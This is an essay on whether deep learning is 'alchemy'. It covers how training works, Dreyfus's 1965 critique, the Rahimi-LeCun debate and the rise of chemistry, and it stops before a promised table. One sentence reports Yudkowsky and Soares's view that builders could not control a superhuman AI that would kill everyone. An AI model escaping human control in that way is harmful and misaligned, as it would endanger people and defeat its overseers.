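# The comparison of AI with alchemy: whether deep learning has a theory, and what that means for predicting it

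## What does it mean to call AI alchemy?

Alchemy was the study of matter that came before modern chemistry. Alchemists heated, dissolved and distilled substances, often in the hope of turning cheap metals into gold. They never made gold, but they found many procedures that worked, without a sound explanation of why. The alchemy comparison is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) now also has recipes that work but no general theory that explains them or predicts new results. The claim is about deep learning, the approach behind today's leading AI systems, in which people adjust the numbers in a many-layered neural network until the network does well on data.

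According to the Windows on Theory blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), when the researcher Ali Rahimi used the word "alchemy" in a 2017 speech, he meant that the field relied more and more on tricks that work well but are poorly understood. Researchers still use the word. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe the training and use of large models as "more alchemy than science", although they expect a theory to come.

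People who call AI alchemy can mean several things, and some of these may be true while others are false. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know roughly what happens when someone trains a network.

### How training works

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026), a 200-line program that learns to produce plausible first names, is a complete example small enough to follow. It trains on about 32,000 real names. Given the letters of a name so far, the network outputs a probability for each of 27 possible next symbols, the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name. It computes these probabilities through a fixed series of multiplications, additions and similar simple operations. These use 4,192 adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random.

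Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. For each letter of the name, the program takes the probability *p* that the network gave to the letter that actually came next and computes −ln *p*. This value is 0 when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The loss for the name is the average of these values. An untrained network spreads its probability roughly evenly over the 27 symbols, so its loss is about ln 27, or 3.3.

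The program then works out, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. These rates of change together form the gradient, and the chain rule of calculus gives them exactly. Karpathy illustrates the calculation with two numbers, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, and a stand-in for the loss, *L* = *ab* + *a*, which comes to 8. The rate of change is 4 for *a* and 2 for *b*, so raising *a* by 0.001 raises *L* by about 0.004. To lower *L*, one moves each number a little against its own rate of change:

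new value = old value − learning rate × rate of change

With a learning rate of 0.01, *a* becomes 1.96, *b* becomes 2.98, and *L* falls from 8 to about 7.80. This method is called gradient descent, and Karpathy's program uses a refined version that also keeps running averages of recent gradients.

Each adjustment has very little effect, so the program makes 1,000 of them, using one name each time, or about 3% of the list in total. The loss fell from 3.37 at the first step to around 2.37 by the end, though not at every step, because some names are harder to predict than others (it was 3.42 at the second). The network started by giving the correct next letter a typical chance of 1 in 27 and finished at about 1 in 11. That is still poor, but it is enough for the program to produce "karia" and "vialan".

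A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, goes through the same loop. Its symbols are about 100,000 words and pieces of words, so an untrained model starts with a loss of roughly 11.5. The model has hundreds of billions of parameters and trains on trillions of these symbols, using thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) for months. A model's compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run it. In a second stage, called post-training, developers train the model further on sample conversations, and then on its own answers after people or programs have scored them. This turns a model that continues text into a chatbot.

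A low loss means that a model is good at predicting text. Most users want to know whether it can do other things, such as solve an algebra problem or repair a program. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Three examples from Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a detailed account of how one company trained a small language model, are MMLU, with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects; GSM8K, with about 1,300 school mathematics problems; and HumanEval, with 164 short programming tasks. A benchmark score is a proxy for these abilities, and it can mislead if the questions were already in the training data or if the model has picked up a shortcut. Timothy Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates such a shortcut with image classifiers that recognise cows much better on grass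 than on a beach.

### What people calculate and what they try out

Much of deep learning can be calculated exactly, including the gradient and the number of parameters. A short multiplication also gives the memory a model will need to keep track of a long text, even before anyone trains it. For one version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a text of 8,192 symbols, Hugging Face calculates 4 gigabytes. Researchers can also record every parameter and gradient at any moment of training. Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to complexity, since the equations are known but involve too many interacting parts for anyone to solve them in a realistic case.

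People have to choose other settings, called hyperparameters, before training begins, because the gradient doesn't determine them. These include the network's width, the number of layers, the size of each adjustment (set by the learning rate) and the length of training. Karpathy's program has one layer, represents each letter by a list of 16 numbers, and starts with a learning rate of 0.01.

The learning rate shows why such choices are hard. Suppose the loss were simply *x*², with *x* starting at 1. A learning rate of 0.1 takes *x* to 0.8 and then steadily towards the minimum at 0. With a rate of 1, *x* jumps between −1 and 1 forever, and with 1.1 it goes to −1.2, then 1.44, and further away each time. Algebra shows that any rate between 0 and 1 works here, and that 0.5 reaches the minimum in a single step. But a real network's loss depends on billions of parameters, curves differently in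 each direction and changes its curvature as training proceeds. Nguyen reports that practitioners lack predictive principles, so they often choose hyperparameters by extensive search, manual tuning and expert intuition. According to Karpathy, a bad choice for a large model can waste millions of dollars, so teams first run many smaller experiments to find good settings.

Hugging Face has described doing this work on its own model, SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters. The team started from a design that others had already shown to work, which they call the normal way to begin. For example, Alibaba based its first Qwen models on Meta's Llama design, and Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3. The team then changed one thing at a time, training a small test model with and without each change. They kept a change if it improved the results or brought some other benefit without a significant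 drawback. Researchers call such a test an ablation, and a typical one took the team a day and a half on eight GPUs.

The team ran over 100 of them. They took 115,200 GPU hours, about 42% of the 276,480 used for the main training run, and a restart and debugging took another 46,080. Some results of this kind of work look very much like a shared recipe. The same guide compares eight recent models, from 3 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and the highest learning rate used in training was between 0.0002 and 0.00042 for all of them.

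The share of compute used for research seems to be even higher at the largest companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. Not all of the rest was trial and error, since it includes basic research and the production of artificial training data.

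### Four claims in one word

The alchemy comparison contains at least four claims.

- (a) People find the methods of deep learning by trial and error.
- (b) Nobody can explain why the methods work.
- (c) There is no general law from which anyone could work out in advance what will succeed.
- (d) Predictions about AI are therefore unreliable.

Claim (a) is about how a method was first developed, which later events can't change. Simon and colleagues accept it for deep learning, whose methods they trace "largely" to trial and error. They also point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics, and that early aircraft builders worked by trial and error before much aerodynamic theory existed. Engineers can now explain both machines very well. So (a) may stay true of an invention long after (b) has stopped being true.

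Claim (b) is a matter of degree, and it combines two questions. The first is why training produces networks that do well on data they were not trained on. Among the partial answers, Nguyen mentions theorems showing that a large enough network can approximate a very wide range of functions, and loose statistical results that help explain why more data tends to help. Other facts went against what classical theory led people to expect. For instance, larger networks often do better on new data than smaller ones. The second question is why a particular network gave a particular answer. Often it is unclear even whether to look in single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training process or the data.

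Nguyen points out that medicine also works with incomplete accounts of its mechanisms, yet nobody calls it alchemy. Critics who apply the label to deep learning must therefore mean more than incomplete explanation. Nguyen suggests that deep learning differs from medicine because researchers have no settled way to break its behaviour down into levels and parts, and because the features a network learns rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise.

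(c) is listed separately because prediction is a separate matter from explanation. A law can be derived mathematically or fitted to measurements. Kepler described the orbits of the planets, and Boyle the pressure of gases, before anyone could derive their laws from deeper principles. Deep learning has candidates for fitted laws, above all scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, amount of data and compute. Someone could therefore hold (b) and reject (c) without contradiction.

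Whether (c) is true depends on how widely a law must hold to count as "general". Every law has a range of validity, the conditions under which people know it to hold, and some ranges are much wider than others. The law of gravity, for example, applies both to a falling stone and to the Moon's orbit. Nguyen finds that most regularities in deep learning hold only in closely related settings, and he names scaling laws as one of a few exceptions.

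Claim (d) is a conclusion from the other three, but it follows only if reliable prediction requires a theory, which is not obvious. People can forecast by trend extrapolation, which means continuing a measured curve without a theory of why it has its shape. This sometimes works and sometimes fails badly. Having the right equations doesn't guarantee a forecast either. Simon and colleagues mention the flow of a liquid through a pipe in a passage on what physics can teach AI research. Solving for the exact path of a turbulent flow is extremely difficult, but a single number, computed from the width of the pipe and the speed, density and viscosity of the liquid, is enough to tell whether the flow will be turbulent.

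### Four things one might want to predict

The pipe example also shows that the question "is it predictable?" is incomplete without saying what one wants to predict. In AI there are at least four possibilities, and the answer may well differ from one to the next.

The narrowest prediction is whether a particular method will help, such as a new kind of layer or a new source of data. Intuition can be a bad guide here. Hugging Face warn that training on a large archive of scientific papers can make small language models worse, though one might expect it to be excellent material, and suggest that the narrow academic style is the cause. Designers need this kind of prediction, and it is the kind that (a) and (c) bear on most directly.

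Once a team has fixed its training recipe, it may want to predict the final loss. This loss is an average over a very large amount of text, and averages can follow a regular pattern even when the individual values do not.

A third thing to predict is what the finished model can do, which does not simply follow from its loss. Training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on ordinary web pages, because encyclopedia text is easier to predict, but Hugging Face note that it does not produce a more capable model. The loss is also an average over all symbols, so it can hide a large improvement in one skill. If one symbol in a thousand belongs to the answer to a sum, and the loss on those symbols drops from 2 to 1, the model has become much better at sums, but the overall loss falls by only 0.001. Post-training then changes the model again. The International AI Safety Report of February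 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, describes the way models acquire new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

The last thing to predict is the pace of the whole field, meaning how good the best models will be in two years or in ten. This depends on how networks learn, but also on money, chips, electricity and the number of people working on the problem. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Even a complete theory of neural networks would not predict that figure. But a forecaster who cannot say which of a hundred new methods will succeed may still have reason to expect that some will, much as an insurer can estimate the number of house fires next year without knowing which houses will burn.

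## Who has made the comparison, and what did they conclude?

The comparison is older than deep learning. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it against a very different kind of AI and concluded that progress was about to stop. More recent critics have used it to warn that AI is advancing too fast for anyone to understand.

### Dreyfus and the hand-written programs

RAND, an American research organisation, recruited Dreyfus to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. According to Brey (2001), the contact came through Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) checked the field's claims against its results.

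Most of the programs he examined followed rules that people had written by hand. A programmer decided how to represent a chess position or a logical formula, and added rules of thumb, called heuristics, for cases with too many possibilities to check, as there always are in chess. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a hostile reply from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Papert (1968) took 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 in checkers. At those averages, looking six moves ahead means checking about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess.

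Dreyfus compared researchers' predictions with their results. In 1957 Herbert Simon had said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would prove an important new theorem and would write music that critics admired. Eight years later, Dreyfus found that early success on easy cases had been followed by unexpected difficulty in almost every area he examined. A program called the Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work of logic in 1957. In 1960 a researcher who had written a geometry program expected machines to be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not doing so by then. In translation, researchers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954. Five government agencies then spent about $16 million, and researchers mainly learned how complicated syntax and meaning are. The chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague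 J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960 and had not improved since.

Dreyfus's explanation was that people don't think the way the programs worked. He quoted a chess player who, thinking aloud, first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and only then began to count out moves, which was all the programs could do. Dreyfus argued that the player noticed the rook without any search, because information from the whole board stayed at the edge of his attention. People can also tell the essential features of a problem from incidental ones, and they can leave a word or a goal vague until the situation settles it. Dreyfus thought a digital computer needed everything spelled out in advance. To bet on a horse race, it might have to consider whether the horse was allergic to goldenrod or whether the jockey had just quarrelled with the owner, and nobody could complete such a list.

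From this he concluded that digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems, including checkers and much of logic, but would make only limited progress at chess. Ordinary language and other open-ended activities would need "computers of an entirely different sort". He first wrote that the boundary of what digital computers could do "may be near", and twenty pages later that it "is near".

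Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy at the end of his paper. He wrote that alchemists had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt, and after centuries of failure still believed they could turn lead into gold. People eventually made gold from lead, but only by working on the atomic nucleus. Dreyfus complained that AI researchers were also working at the wrong level.

Dreyfus was attacking the inference from early success to eventual success, which is not quite any of the four claims set out earlier. AI researchers did have a theory, that all thinking consists of discrete steps which a program can copy, but he thought it was false. Nor were the programs mysterious, since their authors could read them line by line. The researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had written that nobody had ever shown an insurmountable hurdle between existing programs and human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote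 their passage as a fifteenth-century defence of the philosopher's stone, the substance that was supposed to turn any metal into gold. The passage reads just as well that way, which is a fair objection to the argument but not evidence that AI would fail.

### How his forecast fared

Dreyfus was right that the optimism would fade. Herbert Simon's ten-year deadline for a computer chess champion passed in 1967, and no computer beat the world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 2*, call several of Dreyfus's points astoundingly prescient for 1965, including that computers would struggle with ambiguous language. They also credit him with spotting the cycle of success, excitement and disappointment when most experts disagreed.

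Chess provided the first evidence that Dreyfus was wrong about the boundary. Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and strong chess player, wrote a program called Mac Hack VI with about fifty heuristics drawn from his knowledge of chess. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it, and *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*, a collection of the program's games, records that Dreyfus lost in 37 moves. A newsletter then reprinted the game under Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

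He had a point about the sentence, but it was doubtful even as a statement of fact. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, an earlier MIT program could already beat amateurs by 1962. *MacHack Attack*, an article on the history of the program, misquotes him as asserting that no program could defeat a ten-year-old, when he had only reported that one program lost to a ten-year-old. In *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017), a chess coach calls Dreyfus "simply a beginner", so the famous game is weak evidence of the program's strength. Mac Hack's tournament results are better evidence. It entered a human tournament in 1967 and earned a rating of 1400, about the level of a good high-school player.

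Papert's strongest objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the machines of their first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Deep Blue later won at chess largely by counting out moves, examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus had thought this method would reach its limits.

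Language took longer, and Dreyfus was half right about it. Hand-written rules failed to capture how context determines meaning. But today's language models run on digital chips and learn the effects of context from text, without anyone having to list them. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work naturally with patterns and "vague similarities", which describes a neural network fairly well. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate such a device, but dismissed the idea because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take far too long. He did not consider that a network might be useful without accurately copying a brain.

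A commenter on the post by Armstrong and his co-authors objected that someone who always answers "never" will look prophetic whenever progress is slow. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also given the right reasons. Dreyfus's ranking of tasks supports that reply, since he expected formal games to be easier for computers than everyday language, and they were. But he could not use the ranking to determine where the boundary lay between what computers could and could not do.

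### The 2017 speech

By the time AI was again compared to alchemy, its researchers had changed how they judged progress. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that researchers and their funders treated AI as a basic science until the late 1980s. They trace the later focus on ever-larger deep learning models to a new idea of scientific progress that began in that decade, and they treat benchmarks as central to the change. A benchmark scores every method by the same rule, so a researcher can keep whatever scores higher without knowing why it does. Koch and Peterson credit the focus on large models with great achievements but blame it for holding back work on explaining them.

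In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht won a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper of lasting influence. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as saying that "Alchemy worked", since it gave people metallurgy, dyes, medicines and modern glass-making, so he was not calling machine learning a failure. But alchemists also believed they could make gold and cure diseases with leeches. Rahimi supported the comparison with technical examples, including a popular training technique whose benefits nobody could properly explain.

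Rahimi was worried about where people were using the results. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he said that researchers were building systems that govern healthcare and shape public debate, and that he wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge". He did not predict that the methods would stop working, and their growing use made the problem more pressing.

The audience gave Rahimi a 40-second ovation, Matthew Hutson reported in *Science* the following spring (online title: *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy*). Rahimi told Hutson that many researchers felt they were "operating on an alien technology". François Chollet, then also at Google, was harsher, describing people as relying on "folklore and magic spells" (quoted in Willison 2018).

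Hutson (2018), in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, separates this complaint from two others that people often confuse with it. One is that researchers cannot reproduce each other's results. The other is the "black box" problem, that it is hard to explain why a particular system gave a particular answer. Rahimi complained that the whole field had become a black box, in which nobody knew why some algorithms worked and others did not. His complaint is mostly (b) and (c) in the earlier list.

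Rahimi's remedies were modest. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote that the problem was one of teaching, not theory, and that "Math for math's sake won't help." He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that people with good intuitions could pass those intuitions on to newcomers. In a paper at another conference in 2018, he and several colleagues proposed testing a new algorithm by removing its parts one at a time and checking whether the whole still worked. These tests, called ablations, show which parts matter but not why. Hugging Face later ran hundreds of them on SmolLM3.

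### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook and a pioneer of neural networks, answered the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but wrote that inventing new methods is also a goal, and that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. He gave the examples of the telescope, which came before optical theory, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He argued that this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

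LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because it had already done damage. A loss like the earlier *x*² is convex, or bowl-shaped, so training with a small enough learning rate is certain to approach the bottom. A neural network's loss can have many separate valleys, and nobody could guarantee that training would end in a good one, though in practice it often did. LeCun wrote that researchers nevertheless abandoned neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else. His list of inferior methods included "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the prize-winning paper on random features.

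Distrust of unproven methods was probably not the only cause of this neglect. AlexNet, the network that revived the field in 2012, needed over a million labelled images and fast graphics chips, neither of which researchers had in 1995.

LeCun advised working on the theory instead of complaining, and he was organising a workshop on it himself. He wrote that criticising practitioners for not having a theory yet was like criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, the engineer who founded the theory of heat engines. When Rahimi asked for simple theorems, LeCun replied that there might never be any specific to neural networks, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity.

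### Steam engines and aeroplanes before their theories

LeCun is right that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen had a working engine in 1712, and Watt patented a far more efficient design in 1769. Carnot published his theory in 1824, and others put the laws of thermodynamics into their modern form around 1850. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* also describes those laws as emerging from a long and confused period of tinkering with engines. Some of LeCun's other examples are weaker. Radio did precede information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves two decades before anyone produced them on purpose. Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what a general-purpose computer could and could not compute, before anyone had built an electronic one.

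Early engine builders didn't have to rely on tinkering alone, because they could calculate the maximum force on a piston. In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Physicists had measured that pressure in the previous century, at roughly 14.7 pounds per square inch. A piston 20 inches across has an area of 314 square inches, so the air would push it with at most about 4,600 pounds of force.

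Engineers found out by experiment how much coal an engine would burn. Around 1770 John Smeaton built a small test engine, varied one thing at a time, and drew up a table of good proportions for engines of different sizes. From 1811 the mines of Cornwall published monthly figures for the work their engines did per bushel of coal, rather like a benchmark, and the average more than tripled in about three decades. Someone who extended that curve would have predicted the average well for years.

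What nobody could say before Carnot was where the improvement had to end. His theory, in the form that later physicists gave it, sets a maximum for the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

maximum share = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 degrees above absolute zero) and a condenser at 40 °C (313), the limit is about 16%, whatever the design. The formula also shows that widening the gap between the two temperatures raises the limit.

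Flight is a more complicated precedent. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, when mathematicians were only beginning to work out how a wing produces lift. There was no usable theory of real wings until about 1918. But the equations of fluid motion dated from the first half of the nineteenth century. They were too hard to solve for a wing, just as the equations of deep learning are too hard to solve for a large network.

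The Wrights used a fitted formula instead:

lift = *k* × wing area × speed² × *C*

Here *k* is a constant for air and *C* depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The accepted value of *k*, in pounds, square feet and miles per hour, was 0.005. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, the brothers concluded that the true value was about 0.0033, so the old one had overstated lift by about 50%. They then built a wind tunnel and measured small model wings of many shapes, which let them calculate how large a wing they needed to carry a given weight at a given speed. The formula had a limited range because *C* changes near the speed of sound, but they were flying at about 30 miles an hour.

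Invention can come long before theory, as LeCun argued, but Smeaton and the Wrights also did what Rahimi had asked for by running simple experiments on small parts of the problem and recording the results in a form others could use. LeCun's list also included only inventions that succeeded and later got a theory. The Windows on Theory post gives a less encouraging precedent, cryptography before Shannon, which its author also compares to alchemy when teaching the subject. For centuries people relied on ciphers that seemed secure until somebody broke them.

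### The exchange of 2023

The comparison returned in 2023, after ChatGPT had brought AI to public attention, but with a different conclusion. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, told VentureBeat that AI was alchemy and that its builders thought their work was magical. Around the same time, though apparently not in reply to the interview, LeCun wrote online that some people who think theory has magical properties dismiss genuine engineering as alchemy. He linked to one of his earlier talks. *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That’s Not a Bad Thing*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge, summarises the talk as presenting deep learning as an engineering science, which aims to invent things, by intuition and luck if necessary, with theory usually following.

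Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had used the word himself that May. Asked whether ChatGPT had surprised him even though he had built it, he said that of course it had, because "what we build is a process which builds the thing". He compared that process to a refinery, or to alchemy, because it extracts the secrets of the data and puts them into a network. He said the result was so mysterious that one could study it for years.

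Gilbert disputed LeCun's precedents. He argued that earlier engineers understood the mechanisms they used because they built on natural science. Someone who can dam a stream can work out how to dam a river, he said, because the same theory covers both, whereas large language models are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate". This overstates the history. Steam engines had been running for a century by 1824, when Carnot still thought of heat as a kind of fluid. A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. Newcomen's successors knew that pressure and piston area determined the force, and the Wrights knew that speed and wing area determined the lift. It is much less clear which few quantities determine what a language model will be able to do.

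Gilbert also said that LeCun's generation had fought to have its methods accepted as science, while many younger researchers, funded by companies that hope to build superintelligence, were much less interested in theory. "The alchemists are now in charge," he said. He gave no measurements to support this, and researchers' motives may not matter much for what the systems can do.

### What the outputs mean

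Sutskever's remark that one could study the result for years raises a problem that even a complete theory of training might not solve. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers of language Cappelen and Dever argue that nobody has a good account of why an AI system's outputs mean what people take them to mean, which they call the "content problem".

They illustrate it with an imaginary system called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550. The bank tells her that the number represents her creditworthiness. She asks what makes it represent that, and the bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. Nothing in the network is about credit. The same network, trained on different examples, might have estimated her political affiliation instead. She points to one neuron whose output is 13,483 and asks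 what the bank can tell about her from that number, and the bank replies that it can tell nothing from that number alone.

Cappelen and Dever don't think this is hopeless, because looking inside a person's skull wouldn't reveal what their words mean either. Philosophers explain the meaning of words partly by things outside the speaker, such as causes in the environment and the habits of a community. Cappelen and Dever propose adapting such explanations to AI, so that a score would get its meaning partly from how people trained the system and what it is for.

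The question matters in practice because SmartCredit, the system in their example, learned to match scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. Its score for Lucie could therefore represent how likely she is to repay, or what an assessor would have said about her. These differ when the assessors were prejudiced or mistaken. Predicting the system's loss on the old cases, even to three decimal places, would not show which of the two the bank is using.

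### Opposite forecasts from the same image

Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy to predict that AI would stall. Gilbert used the comparison to describe a technology whose builders had got ahead of science. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, use it to support the view that the builders could not control such an AI. The comparison can support these different conclusions because alchemists never made gold but did make glass, dyes and medicines without knowing why their procedures worked. Dreyfus was thinking of the failure to make gold, while the later critics assume that the procedures work and worry about what else they will produce.

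Neither forecast follows from the lack of a theory alone. Cornish engineers improved their engines for decades without a theory, while alchemists worked for centuries without one and made no gold. Neither group could tell from its lack of a theory whether it would succeed, but the engineers had monthly figures that kept improving, and the alchemists had no such evidence of progress.

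## What did chemistry have that alchemy lacked?

Alchemists had more theory and better laboratory habits than people who compare AI with alchemy usually assume. *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (Gavranović, 2024) gives the popular account, in which early researchers made practical advances without knowing about protons, electrons or the periodic table, and most of their theories turned out to be wrong. He thinks deep learning is at the same stage, because "There is no periodic table of neural network architectures."

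Chemists acquired all this knowledge in stages. They had the periodic table in 1869 and soon used it to predict new elements, more than twenty years before anyone discovered the electron. They first needed something more ordinary, which took them about a century to get.

### What alchemists already had

For centuries the leading theory was that all metals consist of sulphur and mercury, in different proportions and degrees of purity. These were not quite the ordinary substances of those names. The theory had some evidence behind it, since molten metals look like mercury and many ores smell of sulphur when roasted. It was wrong, but it gave alchemists a reason to expect that they could turn lead into gold by correcting the mixture.

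The historians William Newman and Lawrence Principe have shown that alchemists could be careful experimenters. They studied the notebooks of George Starkey, a seventeenth-century alchemist who taught the chemist Robert Boyle, and found him planning experiments, recording failures and revising his procedures. Principe has also repeated old recipes in a modern laboratory. One, written in deliberately obscure language, describes a metallic tree that grows inside a sealed flask. Principe worked out which substances the author meant, heated gold with a specially prepared mercury, and grew the tree.

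Some alchemists weighed their materials too. Jan Baptist van Helmont, who believed he had turned mercury into gold, planted a 5-pound willow in 200 pounds of dried soil and gave it nothing but water. Five years later the tree weighed about 169 pounds, and the soil had lost only about 2 ounces. He concluded that 164 pounds of wood, bark and root had come from water alone. He was wrong because a tree takes much of its mass from the air, which he had not weighed.

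The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev gave alchemists some credit in an 1889 London lecture, *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*. He said that the old hope of finding one basic matter behind all substances had prompted careful experiments, which later chemists built on. He also implied that chemists had only recently made a habit of experiment. Carmen Giunta, a chemist who annotated the lecture, finds this puzzling, since Boyle was already arguing from experiments in 1661.

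Alchemists lacked a good way to pool their results. They hid substances behind code names such as "green lion", so two readers of the same recipe might use different materials. No one could extract the "sulphur" from a piece of lead and weigh it. When an attempt to make gold failed, the alchemist could always blame impure ingredients and keep the theory.

### From weighing to atomic weights

Antoine Lavoisier avoided van Helmont's mistake by including the air in his accounts. In the 1770s most chemists believed that a metal gives off a substance, phlogiston, when it turns to powder in a fire. Lavoisier heated mercury for twelve days in a closed vessel and found that a red powder formed while some of the air disappeared. He then heated 45 grains of the powder more strongly. It turned back into 41.5 grains of mercury and gave off 7 to 8 cubic inches of gas. The solid had therefore lost

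45 − 41.5 = 3.5 grains

The gas, which Lavoisier later named oxygen, weighs about half a grain per cubic inch, so 7 cubic inches of it weigh 3.5 grains. This accounted for all the weight the powder lost when it turned back into mercury. The mercury had taken the gas from the air when it turned to powder, and Lavoisier did not need phlogiston to explain the change.

In 1789 Lavoisier published a list of 33 simple substances, or elements. He counted a substance as simple if nobody had yet broken it down, so the list was provisional. It included light and heat, which are not substances, and lime, which chemists later separated into calcium and oxygen. According to Giunta's notes, the idea of an element had hardly changed since Boyle, but Boyle had been reluctant to say which substances were elements. By naming them, Lavoisier gave other chemists specific claims to correct.

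Joseph Proust then argued that a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by weight. Water, for instance, contains 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen, so burning 1 gram of hydrogen in 10 grams of oxygen produces 9 grams of water and leaves 2 grams of oxygen unused. Claude Berthollet objected that metals can form alloys in almost any proportion. He was right about alloys, and chemists kept Proust's law by restricting it to compounds.

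Carbon forms two common gases with oxygen. In one, 12 grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen, and in the other with 32 grams, exactly twice as much. John Dalton explained such ratios in 1808 by proposing that every element consists of atoms with a characteristic weight. A carbon atom can combine with one oxygen atom or two, but not one and a half.

Dalton still couldn't determine what the atoms weighed. If a particle of water contains one atom each of hydrogen and oxygen, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, the oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much. Dalton wrongly assumed one of each because it was simpler. In 1811, Amedeo Avogadro proposed that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules. Since two litres of hydrogen combine with one litre of oxygen, this meant that water must contain two hydrogen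 atoms for each oxygen atom. Most chemists ignored him for nearly fifty years, and many prominent ones doubted that atoms existed.

Chemists had had good enough measurements for years, but they had not agreed on what they were measuring. In 1860 they met in Karlsruhe, Germany, to settle the matter. They did not reach agreement, but Stanislao Cannizzaro's pamphlet, which applied Avogadro's idea consistently, cleared up most of the confusion within a few years. Mendeleev, who was there, later said that nobody could have discovered the periodic law without the resulting atomic weights. Potassium, rubidium and caesium have atomic weights of 39, 85 and 133, and calcium, strontium and barium come just after them, at 40, 87 and 137. In the system many chemists had been using, calcium, strontium and barium had the values 20, 43.5 and 68.5, which hid the pattern.

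### Predicting elements nobody had seen

In 1869 Mendeleev arranged the 60 or so known elements by atomic weight and found that similar properties recurred at intervals. Where the next known element did not fit the pattern, he left a gap. His first table had the entries "?=68" and "?=70" beside aluminium and silicon, for missing elements with those atomic weights (Scerri and Worrall, 2001, *Prediction and the Periodic Table*). In 1871 he described these elements in detail and named them eka-aluminium and eka-silicon.

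His method was to interpolate from the surrounding elements, as Stewart (2018), in *Mendeleev's predictions*, explains. The neighbours of eka-silicon were silicon (28) and tin (118) in its own family, and eka-aluminium (68, itself a prediction) and arsenic (75) on either side. A plain average of the four gives

(28 + 118 + 68 + 75) ÷ 4 = 72.25

and Mendeleev's published figure was 72. He estimated densities in a similar way, through a quantity called atomic volume, which is atomic weight divided by density. In 1870 he had put the atomic volume of eka-silicon at 13, and 72 ÷ 13 is about 5.5. For eka-aluminium he had 11.5, and 68 ÷ 11.5 is about 5.9. The philosopher Andrea Woody has questioned whether he really relied on the table for his predictions, but *How Mendeleev issued his predictions* argues that he did.

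Chemists discovered eka-aluminium, now called gallium, in 1875 and eka-silicon, now called germanium, in 1886. The measured values below are modern, and the densities are in grams per cubic centimetre.

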